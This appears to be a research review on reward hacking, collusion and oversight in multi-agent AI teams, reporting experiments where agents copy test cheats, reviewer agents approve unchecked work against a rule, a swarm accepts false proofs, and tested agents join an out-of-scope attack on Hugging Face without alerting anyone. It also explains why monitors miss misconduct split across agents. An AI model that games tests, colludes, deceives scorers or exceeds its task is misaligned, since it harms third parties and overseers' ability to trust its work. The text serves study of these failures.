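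Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. The first agents to cheat therefore seem to have done so because they were told that passing the visible tests was enough, rather than because they were in a team.

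Some models also copied cheats they saw in the record. When Vaid planted one cheat marked "accepted" there, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44 to 96 per cent, and GPT-4.1's rose from 9 to 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, an earlier Claude model copied readily and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all, so neither study is a good basis for ranking developers.

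A colleague's cheat might influence an agent by showing it a method or by suggesting that the team allows cheating. To separate the two, Vaid kept the code the same and changed how the record described it. Luna cheated in 96 per cent of cases when the record marked the cheat as accepted, but in 68 per cent when it had an extra line about an audit reversing that decision. Approval evidently made a difference, but most agents copied the method without it. Luna copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it came from a colleague, and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt.

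An agent can learn a shortcut from code that a reviewer has rejected if that code stays where the agent can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Hu and colleagues did find that review reduced the number of hacks their teams delivered. Vaid suggests removing rejected code from the shared record, but nobody had yet tested this.

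The influence faded when the example was no longer in view. On a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record to copy, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheat that spreads on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

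Some agents may have cheated simply because they saw honest work failing. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest colleagues fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread in the networks to 12 per cent. Warnings worked much less well once a record had marked the cheat as accepted. This may be one reason why agents in an earlier research swarm could report a cheat but not stop it.

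### Peers in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI lets agents delegate work and talk to one another in a fraction of its training and evaluation runs, but the agents in this test were supposed to work in isolation. They got around that restriction, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier agents communicating in unexpected ways in May.

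METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

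Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, which acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave two of the reasons that appear in Vaid's experiments, that honest work can't complete the task and that others are taking the shortcut. But an agent's written reasons may leave out what influenced it. Axios also reports that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI and that none did.

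The high rate of participation has other possible explanations. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse more than a motive. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed that the attack could work, and participation climbed rapidly after that. The agents that joined later may have followed their peers, or they may have joined because the attack now looked like a promising way to find out how their own tasks would be scored. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to act as subagents played an important part in making them defer to other agents.

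The company launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and METR studied only those that used the board. Comparing these agents with others that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board would better show how much the board's users changed each other's behaviour. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Agents passed on mistaken beliefs as well as methods. Early on, they worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had reached in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check, yet one agent passed this belief to a successor, which then coordinated hundreds of others in projects to deceive the scorer.

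## Why is it harder to detect than reward hacking by one agent?

When several agents handle the same piece of work, an investigator who suspects a shortcut has to find out which agent took it, and sometimes whether any of them did. Much of this difficulty comes from how the workflow divides the work, and would exist even if no agent tried to hide anything.

### One score for two agents

Suppose a coder writes a correct program 90 per cent of the time. If a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the faulty programs and the coder fixes them, the team succeeds on 98 per cent of tasks. If the reviewer approves everything, the team succeeds on 90 per cent. Over 50 tasks, that is about 49 successes with the careful reviewer and 45 with the one that approves everything.

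The difference is easy to miss, because a team whose reviewer approves everything would still succeed on 48 or more of the 50 tasks about one time in nine. A score of 45 doesn't show that the reviewer is at fault either. If the coder is right only half the time and a careful reviewer turns 80 per cent of its failures into successes, the team also succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks. A single agent's score is just as noisy, but when it falls there is only one agent to examine.

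The reviewer's decisions are more informative than the team's score. About five of the 50 programs are faulty when they reach the reviewer. The careful reviewer catches four of them and the other catches none. But to count these catches, someone must know which programs were faulty before the review, and the final score doesn't record that.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that methods for checking one model's reasoning step by step don't solve this problem. If the final answer is right, these methods usually mark every step as valid, so an empty approval gets the same mark as a thorough review. If the answer is wrong, one version finds the first error and marks everything after it as invalid. In a team, that would penalise a reviewer trying to repair the coder's mistake. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this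 would happen.

### A fault that surfaces in someone else's work

In the bank-statement team, the planner's vague instruction about dates first becomes visible as a wrong total in the coder's program. An investigator who works backwards from that total reaches the coder first, even though the coder did what the planner asked.

In a multi-agent workflow, a bad decision and its result may be in different agents' records, and the agent whose output is wrong may have done well with the information it had. A single agent's bad decision can also take many steps to show its effects, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, but that agent's record contains both the decision and the result.

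*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports on 578 failed team runs on questions that require facts from several sources. The runs averaged three agents and 12.8 turns, and the decisive error came at about the sixth turn, so later agents may have had several chances to notice it. The coder could have opened the bank statements, and the reviewer could have tried files from both banks. If a different choice by any one of the three agents would have saved the run, all three made a decisive error under Ye and colleagues' definition.

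A team's failure is hard to attribute partly because agents interact in intricate ways, according to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a team failure often has several plausible causes, and so allows more than one expert perspective instead of a single correct label.

### Work that nobody did

The coding agents that changed failing test results to passes left a file that an investigator could find. A reviewer that skips a test leaves no such evidence, and its short approval may look the same as one given after a real check.

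Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied omissions by a single agent serving simulated airline and shop customers. They judged success by the final state of a database, so they could replay each run and look for an action that had made the goal unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 of 596 failed runs. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the job.

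They then tested several monitors, measuring how often each ranked a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, where chance is 50 per cent. A language model that read the transcripts scored 43 per cent, statistically no better than chance, and labelled 99 per cent of all runs as failures. Transcript length scored 64 per cent. The best monitor compared the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, with those from successful runs. It scored 79 per cent overall, but only 62 per cent on failures without any tool error. Developers who rent a commercial model usually can't see its activations.

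The agent in these tests succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so a stronger agent's omissions might look different. But the results show that omissions are already hard to detect with only one agent, before a team is involved.

In a team, it is harder to tell which agent should have done the missing work. If an agent works alone and its record contains no test, it didn't run one. But when a reviewer's record lacks a test, the coder may have run it, or the planner may have asked the reviewer to check only the layout. An investigator has to know how the team divided its duties to interpret the missing test, and a vague role description may leave that division unclear.

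### Records that look fine one at a time

The planner wrote a sensible plan, the coder followed it, and the reviewer approved the program after running the tests it found. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately may find nothing wrong, even though the program fails. Anderson gives monitorability as an example of a property that a group can lack even if every member has it.

In one case of deliberate misuse, a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and give them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the agents. The group split the task to avoid detection, but ordinary workflows also split tasks, which can separate an action from the information that would make it look wrong.

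Testing each member before the team starts work can fail for a similar reason. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

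The researchers measured how well each result met the business goal and, separately, how ethical it was. For the proposals, a language model scored ethics using principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the software, the researchers measured ethics by the share of recommended articles that contained misinformation and the share of sepsis cases the system missed. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1.

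| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Part of the ethics gap in the proposals arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' work less ethical.

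Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between teams and single agents to the division of work. Team members with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while single agents worked on the whole problem. For the news recommender, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used one without explicit safeguards.

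Reviewers did little to correct this. They tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one run, an agent came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. The colleague's record would show a request, a review and an approval, just as it would after a proper review.

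Someone who had tested only a single copy of Opus 4.1 would have expected better conduct than the team delivered. The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed this gap in two settings but not in the third, so a good result for a single agent is an unreliable guide to how a team will behave, even after the model improves. But Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference between single agents and teams for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, and GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics by itself.

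The researchers found the teams' misconduct by scoring the finished proposals and programs, so the study doesn't show that misconduct is hard to see once someone looks at the team. They didn't train any agent on the business scores, so the results are evidence about how teams handle competing aims rather than about learned reward hacking.

### Running the team again

Developers who suspect that the reviewer adds nothing can run the team without it and see whether the result changes. For a team of five agents that takes 40 steps, leaving out each agent once would take five reruns, and changing each step once would take another 40. Because agents behave differently between attempts, one rerun per test isn't enough, and running each test ten times would take 450 reruns.

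Even ten repeats would reveal only a large effect. By a standard calculation, developers would need about 140 runs with the reviewer and 140 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 98 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one.

They can save some work by keeping everything that happened before the changed step. The 40 reruns then regenerate 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 steps, the equivalent of 20.5 full runs. Checking a lone agent's 40 steps would take the same amount of work, so the extra work in a team comes from testing the agents and their combinations. If two reviewers duplicate each other's work, leaving out both may do serious damage even though leaving out either one changes nothing. Five agents can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and Yang and colleagues' proposed method of dividing credit uses all of them.

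What replaces the missing agent also matters. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the original run up to that agent's first turn, then letting the others continue while the missing agent sends nothing or a fixed model answers for it. If the workflow treats a missing review as approval, removing a reviewer that approves everything changes nothing, which correctly suggests that the reviewer was idle. But if the workflow waits for an approval that never comes, the idle reviewer will seem essential. The other agents may also adapt, for instance if the coder tests its program more carefully when there is no reviewer.

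Researchers avoid some of these problems when they create the failures themselves. For *Who&When Pro* (2026), they replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then introduced an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. A developer facing an unexplained failure has no successful version of the same run to start from and has to search for the cause.

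### How often can a model find the culprit?

Reading the log takes less work than rerunning the team, and researchers have tested how well language models can use it to trace failures to an agent and a step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs from 127 systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for naming the exact step was right 14.2 per cent. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer. The methods were better at showing which agents caused most failures across many runs than at explaining a single failure.

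A program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams for 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores for both groups with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The table compares the paper's method, which represents a run as a graph, with asking the model about the log one step at a time. All figures are percentages.

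| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| Influence graph | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents another graph method, CHIEF, which identified the right agent in 72.4 per cent of the hand-designed team's failures. That was the best result for that group, and CHIEF tied for the best at identifying the step. Across both groups, the influence graph identifies the right agent about 69 per cent of the time and the right step about 47 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement since 2025, but an investigator who relied on the influence graph would still blame the wrong agent in nearly a third of cases.

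Identifying the agent responsible is easier than identifying the exact step, partly because there are fewer candidates. In a run with three agents and 13 steps, a random guess has a one in three chance of finding the agent and a one in 13 chance of finding the step. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method identified the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent of cases, but about 60 per cent of its answers were within three steps of the correct one. A person could read those few steps, although a step three away may be a different agent's.

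Some high scores on other benchmarks come from patterns in the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes small judges that scored almost 100 per cent on a benchmark called ALFAgent, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to detect where an agent's reasoning stopped, and when the researchers added relevant reasoning after that point, their scores fell by 31 to 99 points. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always blaming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, mainly because the labels place an omission at the point where the agent gave up. Several published methods beat this kind of guess on other data.

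These benchmarks also include only runs already known to have failed. If a reviewer approves everything, its runs are left out whenever the coder happens to be right, which is 45 times out of 50 in the earlier example. When one of its runs is included, the label identifies a mistake but not the reason for it.

### Is a team really harder to check?

No study seems to have given one agent and a team the same opportunities to cheat and measured how often the same monitor catches each. The claim that teams are harder to check therefore rests on the mechanisms above and on modest attribution scores, which come mostly from tests of teams without a single-agent comparison.

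Existing data would allow a related comparison. *ReCast* reports that Who&When Pro contains failures by both single agents and teams, so researchers could match runs for task and length, then compare how often judges name the right step in each group. Comparing how often judges name the right agent would be pointless, because a single-agent run has only one candidate.

To test whether reward hacking is harder to detect in a team, researchers could make a lone agent and one member of a team take the same shortcut, keep the two records about the same length, and give both to the same monitor. They would also need honest runs of each kind, because a monitor that flags every run would catch all the reward hacking without distinguishing it from honest work.

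A team's reward hacking might be easier to detect than a lone agent's, because the team's agents have to write messages to each other. A lone agent can decide to skip a check without writing that down, and even its written reasoning may disguise a hack, as Hu and colleagues found. In the bank-statement team, anyone can compare the planner's incomplete instruction with the two statements and see what it omitted. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the messages recorded some agents' ethical objections, which other agents ignored before they stopped emailing the agents who had objected. A monitor that read the emails could have noticed this even though the final proposal didn't mention it.

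Separate roles also make reviewing easier to test. Developers can give the reviewer ten programs they know are faulty and count how many it catches, without running the rest of the team. This is harder to do with a lone agent that writes and checks its program in one continuous process.

These advantages depend on which records developers keep. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier attribution benchmarks recorded only what each agent wrote, not the inputs and context that developers use to look for a fault. Without the inputs, an investigator can't tell whether the planner had seen the second bank's statements. Measuring how much a message influenced the next one, as researchers did with the silent reasoning agent, also requires access to the model's predictions.

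Letting judges run code also helps. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that could execute code, run tests and read error logs while investigating failures on a software benchmark. Its best version approached the level of agreement between people. The judge had to separate agents' errors from defects in the benchmark's tasks, so the result isn't comparable with the scores for naming the agent or step at fault, but it suggests that some of the difficulty comes from limiting judges to text.

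Anderson expects training under limits on tokens and turns to push agents towards more efficient messages, which people and monitors may find harder to interpret. He also warns that adding a model to detect bad behaviour won't be enough if the behaviour still earns a high reward, because training would then reward subtler versions of it.

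## Can agents be relied on to check one another?

Judges that read a team's log afterwards often blame the wrong agent, so developers may prefer to have agents check each other during the work. In experiments, some agents have approved work they could not check, and others have exposed cheating without being asked to look for it.

### Approving work without seeing it

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. Over ten episodes, each agent did its own task, such as checking code for a bug, and then accepted or rejected its partner's result. An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received its partner's complete log, the record of every tool call. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no agent ever received a complete log because each could send only about 1,000 characters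 per episode, while the logs typically ran to between 3,000 and 17,000. The rule therefore required the agents to reject every result.

The reward favoured accepting the work. The pair earned 10 points for each correct verdict. When Luo and colleagues ran the same game, about 87 per cent of the work was correct, so accepting work without checking it earned an average of 8.7 points, while rejecting it unchecked earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule read after most of its rejections that its verdict was wrong.

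Across ten models, agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of runs. Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a Polish newspaper report on the study, adds that both agents accepted in 66 per cent of all episodes and that this became their normal practice in 79 per cent of runs.

The newspaper describes three routes to this result. Pairs running on Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 per cent of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually (62.5 per cent) accepted first and earned the points, and its partner then lowered its own standard. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents most often (68 per cent) decided separately to ignore the rule, without discussing it. The researchers call all three collusion, but only the first involves an agreement.

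Each agent also wrote a private note after every episode, which it could read later. In the published runs of Opus 4.6, Luo and colleagues found that an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 97.2 per cent of cases after a note that loosened the rule, and never after a note that didn't. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 63.8 and 11.4 per cent. The notes predict the next verdict well, but they may record a decision rather than cause it.

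### Reward hacking or a bad rule?

The agents' instructions were to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so accepting without the log broke the rule. It was also reward hacking if the designers wanted verdicts based on evidence, because the reward was then a poor proxy and the agents raised it by abandoning the checking it was meant to encourage. If the designers wanted only accurate verdicts, the reward measured exactly that, and accepting served their aim.

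A follow-up study, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can satisfy. This argument has some merit, because a reviewer that obeyed the rule would have rejected 87 correct results in every 100. But the agents could have obeyed the rule by rejecting the results, and they had no instruction to put accuracy first.

The agents also did not judge the summaries well, which makes the adaptation harder to defend. Luo and colleagues' percentages for the untrained Qwen3.6-27B model work out to 174 correct results and 26 faulty ones. The reviewers accepted 124 of the correct results (71 per cent) and 21 of the faulty ones (81 per cent). Twenty-six cases are too few to show that the reviewers favoured faulty work, but nothing in their verdicts suggests they could tell good work from bad. Most of their approvals were right only because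 most of the work was right, as with the reviewer that approves everything.

According to Rzeczpospolita, when the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero. An agent that cared only about points would have accepted every time. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way to judge the work correctly. The model may instead have seen a reward for any approval as a bribe or a test. Both explanations suggest that the model was not simply seeking reward, but the result comes from a single model.

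### Collusion after the reward has gone

Cahyono tested whether agents go back to following the rule once the incentive to break it disappears. He used a shorter version of the game with three models. For each model, he saved the history of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. He then continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

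| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stopped, with a notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never had a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it. Deleting only part of the agents' memory usually did not stop the collusion.

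The penalty was 10 points for each acceptance without the log. If the work was correct 87 per cent of the time, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, accepting now lowered the score by an average of 1.3 points, while rejecting raised it by 1.3. Most pairs kept accepting anyway, although they had only four episodes to adapt to the change. The audit message, which named the violation, had a consistent effect only on GPT-6-Luna.

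Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem either. When the reward stopped, the agent that stayed accepted unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts (in table order), while its new partner never did. When the reward continued, the new partner often learned to accept it too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

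A developer who catches a reviewer approving work without properly checking it would therefore do better to clear both agents' memories than to replace only the reviewer. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so his figures may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

### Does access to the evidence fix it?

In another condition, Cahyono told colluding pairs that they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. Agents that had been colluding behaved almost exactly like new ones as soon as they could follow the rule. He planted only faulty work, so this test can't rule out that the reviewers would have rejected correct work too.

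Luo and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They also ran the game with enough room for the logs, and the untrained reviewers received a complete log for 100 of 200 results. The reviewers accepted 92 of these 100, and the published percentages imply that 11 of the 92 were faulty. Even if all eight rejected results were also faulty, the reviewers missed 11 of 19 faulty results despite having the complete logs.

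The kind of fault may explain the difference. Cahyono planted his, whereas the faults in Luo and colleagues' runs were the model's own mistakes. A reviewer running on the same model may share the misunderstanding that led to the mistake, and so find the log convincing. Neither study tested this by giving the same logs to a different model.

Luo and colleagues also trained the model to accept results only with evidence. When the log couldn't be sent, both agents accepted in 1 per cent of episodes instead of 65 per cent. The trained reviewers still had difficulty judging the evidence. When the log could be sent, they accepted seven faulty results out of at most 16 after receiving it in full.

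### Reviewing one's own code, or someone else's

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in the teams where a cheating planner had passed its shortcuts on to a coder. In self-review, the coder had to say whether its program solved the problem or bypassed the test, and could then revise it. The prompt didn't describe any particular trick. With self-review, every coder produced hacks on fewer problems, but most still produced some.

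Hu and colleagues also gave the code to a separate verifier, an agent that accepts or rejects another agent's work. When verifiers only made a final check, they blocked most hacks. When the team of agents could read the rejections and try again, every verifier reduced the number of hacks delivered, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. This suggests that independent review works better than self-review. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted problems on which the coder produced a hack for self-review, and hacks that got through for verifiers.

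Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary test. A verifier that trusted this pass was relying on the same faulty score as the coder. Verifiers that saw the pass were also generally more lenient towards hacks from commercial models than from open-weight ones, perhaps because the commercial models wrote more convincing code. Developers can avoid some of these errors by hiding the score from the verifier.

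### Whistleblowers with no power

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents had evidence of cheating and many used it, but they could not act on what they found. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro working on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library of accepted proofs.

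The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a way to trick the grader after the group had solved 37 problems. The grader blocked four Lean commands but not local notation, which lets a writer change what a symbol means. An agent could therefore make a hard conjecture trivially true without altering its text. The system put every accepted proof in the shared library, where other agents copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

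*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) gives the same breakdown of the agents as the other press accounts. Of the 100 agents, 9 exploited the flaw readily, 5 exploited it after hesitating, 24 refused and raised the alarm, and 62 never noticed it. Most of the 38 agents that found the flaw behaved well, but the other 62 never looked closely enough at the library to find it.

The objectors did real checking. One found the altered notation in the library after losing a difficult problem, warned others privately and stopped work in protest. Another reproduced the flaw in a test file, refused to use it and posted a public warning. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports that several agents also proposed sound repairs, such as checking that each finished proof established the theorem the organisers had set.

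None of this stopped the cheating. The objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. They sent complaints to the organisers, but nobody read them until the run was over. tbreak, a technology site, quotes the DeepMind researchers as calling this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

Competition between agents probably encouraged both checking and cheating. The first accepted proof locked a problem for good, so honest agents lost problems to cheats and had a reason to inspect suspicious proofs. In the collusion game, by contrast, a reviewer usually gained by approving its partner's work. But competition over proofs also led some agents to start cheating. After seeing false proofs accepted, one decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

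The Next Web and tbreak both report that the split between cheats and objectors recurred in independent runs. This is still a single case, because every agent ran on the same model and faced the same flawed grader. The researchers recommend graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, but the accounts describe no run in which agents had such powers. These powers might not have helped, because if any agent could delete a proof, the 14 cheats could have deleted honest ones.

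### Naming a culprit and recovering

Agents can also identify a misbehaving teammate without being able to repair the damage. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents that had three minutes to cook and serve as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen. In most of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to behave badly about 30 per cent of the time, and criticism could not change its behaviour.

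The researchers tested three kinds of bad behaviour. One agent promised to do one job and did another, a second took over its colleagues' jobs, and a third left half-prepared ingredients in inconvenient places. Teammates directed a correction at the culprit in 90, 88 and 97 per cent of episodes respectively. In 61, 54 and 31 per cent, they also described the problem in the same message.

Teams recovered best from the broken promises, because a teammate could see at once that an agent had said one thing and done another. They hardly recovered at all from the misplaced ingredients. These caused shortages several steps later, so teammates kept repeating requests such as "bring the tomato slice" without working out where the slices had gone. The planner's failure to mention date formats was also hard to trace because its effects appeared later.

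Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the agent at fault and diagnosing the problem in the same message. Their evidence is correlational, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to work around. The agent at fault never changed its behaviour, so teams recovered only by reorganising. When an agent broke its promises, nearly half of the corrections were messages from teammates saying they would do the job themselves.

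### The cost of being suspicious

The researchers then told the other agents to identify which agent was causing a delay and confront it directly. The table gives the average number of soups.

| Team | Mild instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No bad member | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Member breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Member takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Member misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

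The strong instruction raised output by 2.1 soups in the hardest case but lowered a healthy team's output by 3.0 soups, or 37.5 per cent. If misplacing ingredients were the only kind of bad behaviour, the instruction would increase average output only if more than 59 per cent of teams had a member that did this.

Heo and colleagues explain the loss by saying that agents in healthy teams mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and that each accusation interrupted two agents. This explanation must be incomplete, because a healthy team with the strong instruction also did worse than two of the teams with a bad member. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a healthy team under the mild instruction averaged 7.4 soups across all three kitchen layouts, so the figures in the table may come from only one layout.

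Hu and colleagues found a similar cost in coding teams. Even the verifiers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Rejecting honest work can also help hacks to spread, since honest examples dilute them. If a verifier accepts a share a_H of hacks and a share a_N of other passing programs, the factor R by which hacks multiply from one agent to the next becomes

R × a_H / a_N.

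Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks with persuasive comments on hard problems. A verifier that accepts 20 per cent of hacks and 80 per cent of other programs lowers R to 0.85, so the hacks die out. A stricter verifier that accepts 10 per cent of hacks but only 20 per cent of other programs lowers R only to 1.7, so hacks still grow as a share of the team's code, even though half as many get through. The formula assumes that later agents see only accepted code. Vaid found that agents can also copy cheats that a reviewer has rejected, if they see them.

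### Which conditions have researchers tested?

Checking seems to work best when reviewers can see the evidence, don't share the producer's reward and can stop bad work. Some of these conditions are better supported than others.

| Condition | What researchers tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Cahyono let complete logs through, and colluding agents rejected nearly all planted faults | That access is enough for faults the reviewer's own model tends to make, which Luo and colleagues' results make doubtful |
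| Independence from the producer's reward | Cahyono compared pairs with and without a reward, and Hu and colleagues showed or hid the passing score | That a reviewer with a separate reward would keep checking carefully over a long job |
| Power to act | Hu and colleagues' verifiers could block code, but no study compared the same reviewers with and without that power | That DeepMind's objectors would have stopped the cheating if they could have removed false proofs |

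Researchers could fill the last gap fairly easily by rerunning the DeepMind experiment in three versions. In the first, objectors could only complain. In the second, they could suspend a proof until a stronger checker had examined it, and in the third, they could delete it. Counting the false proofs removed and the genuine proofs lost in each version would show whether the power to suspend or delete proofs did more good than harm.

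## Which changes to the reward reduce the problem?

When training a team of agents, developers can try to keep them from learning shortcuts by rewarding each agent for its own contribution instead of the team's score. This complements review, which can only catch a shortcut after an agent has taken it. The main proposals for measuring an agent's contribution all compare the team's result with an imagined one in which the agent was absent or did something else, but they can give the same agent different scores.

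### Three ways to measure a contribution

The simplest measure is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001:

D = (team's result) − (team's result without this agent).

Some versions calculate the second term as if the agent took a fixed default action, rather than as if it were absent. In the earlier example, an agent's effort adds 10 and each of three colleagues adds 10 half the time. If the agent works, its shared reward varies between 10 and 40, but its difference reward is always 10, because the colleagues' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. The subtraction doesn't change which actions benefit the agent, because the second term doesn't depend on what the agent does.

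The counterfactual baseline, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018 in a method called COMA, compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour:

A = (expected result of this action) − (average expected result of the agent's possible actions).

The average weights each of the agent's actions by how likely the agent is to take it, while the other agents' actions stay the same. Suppose a reviewer runs the tests 80 per cent of the time, and the team succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the reviewer runs them and 70 per cent when the reviewer doesn't. The average is 0.86, so running the tests earns 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 and skipping them earns 0.70 − 0.86 = −0.16.

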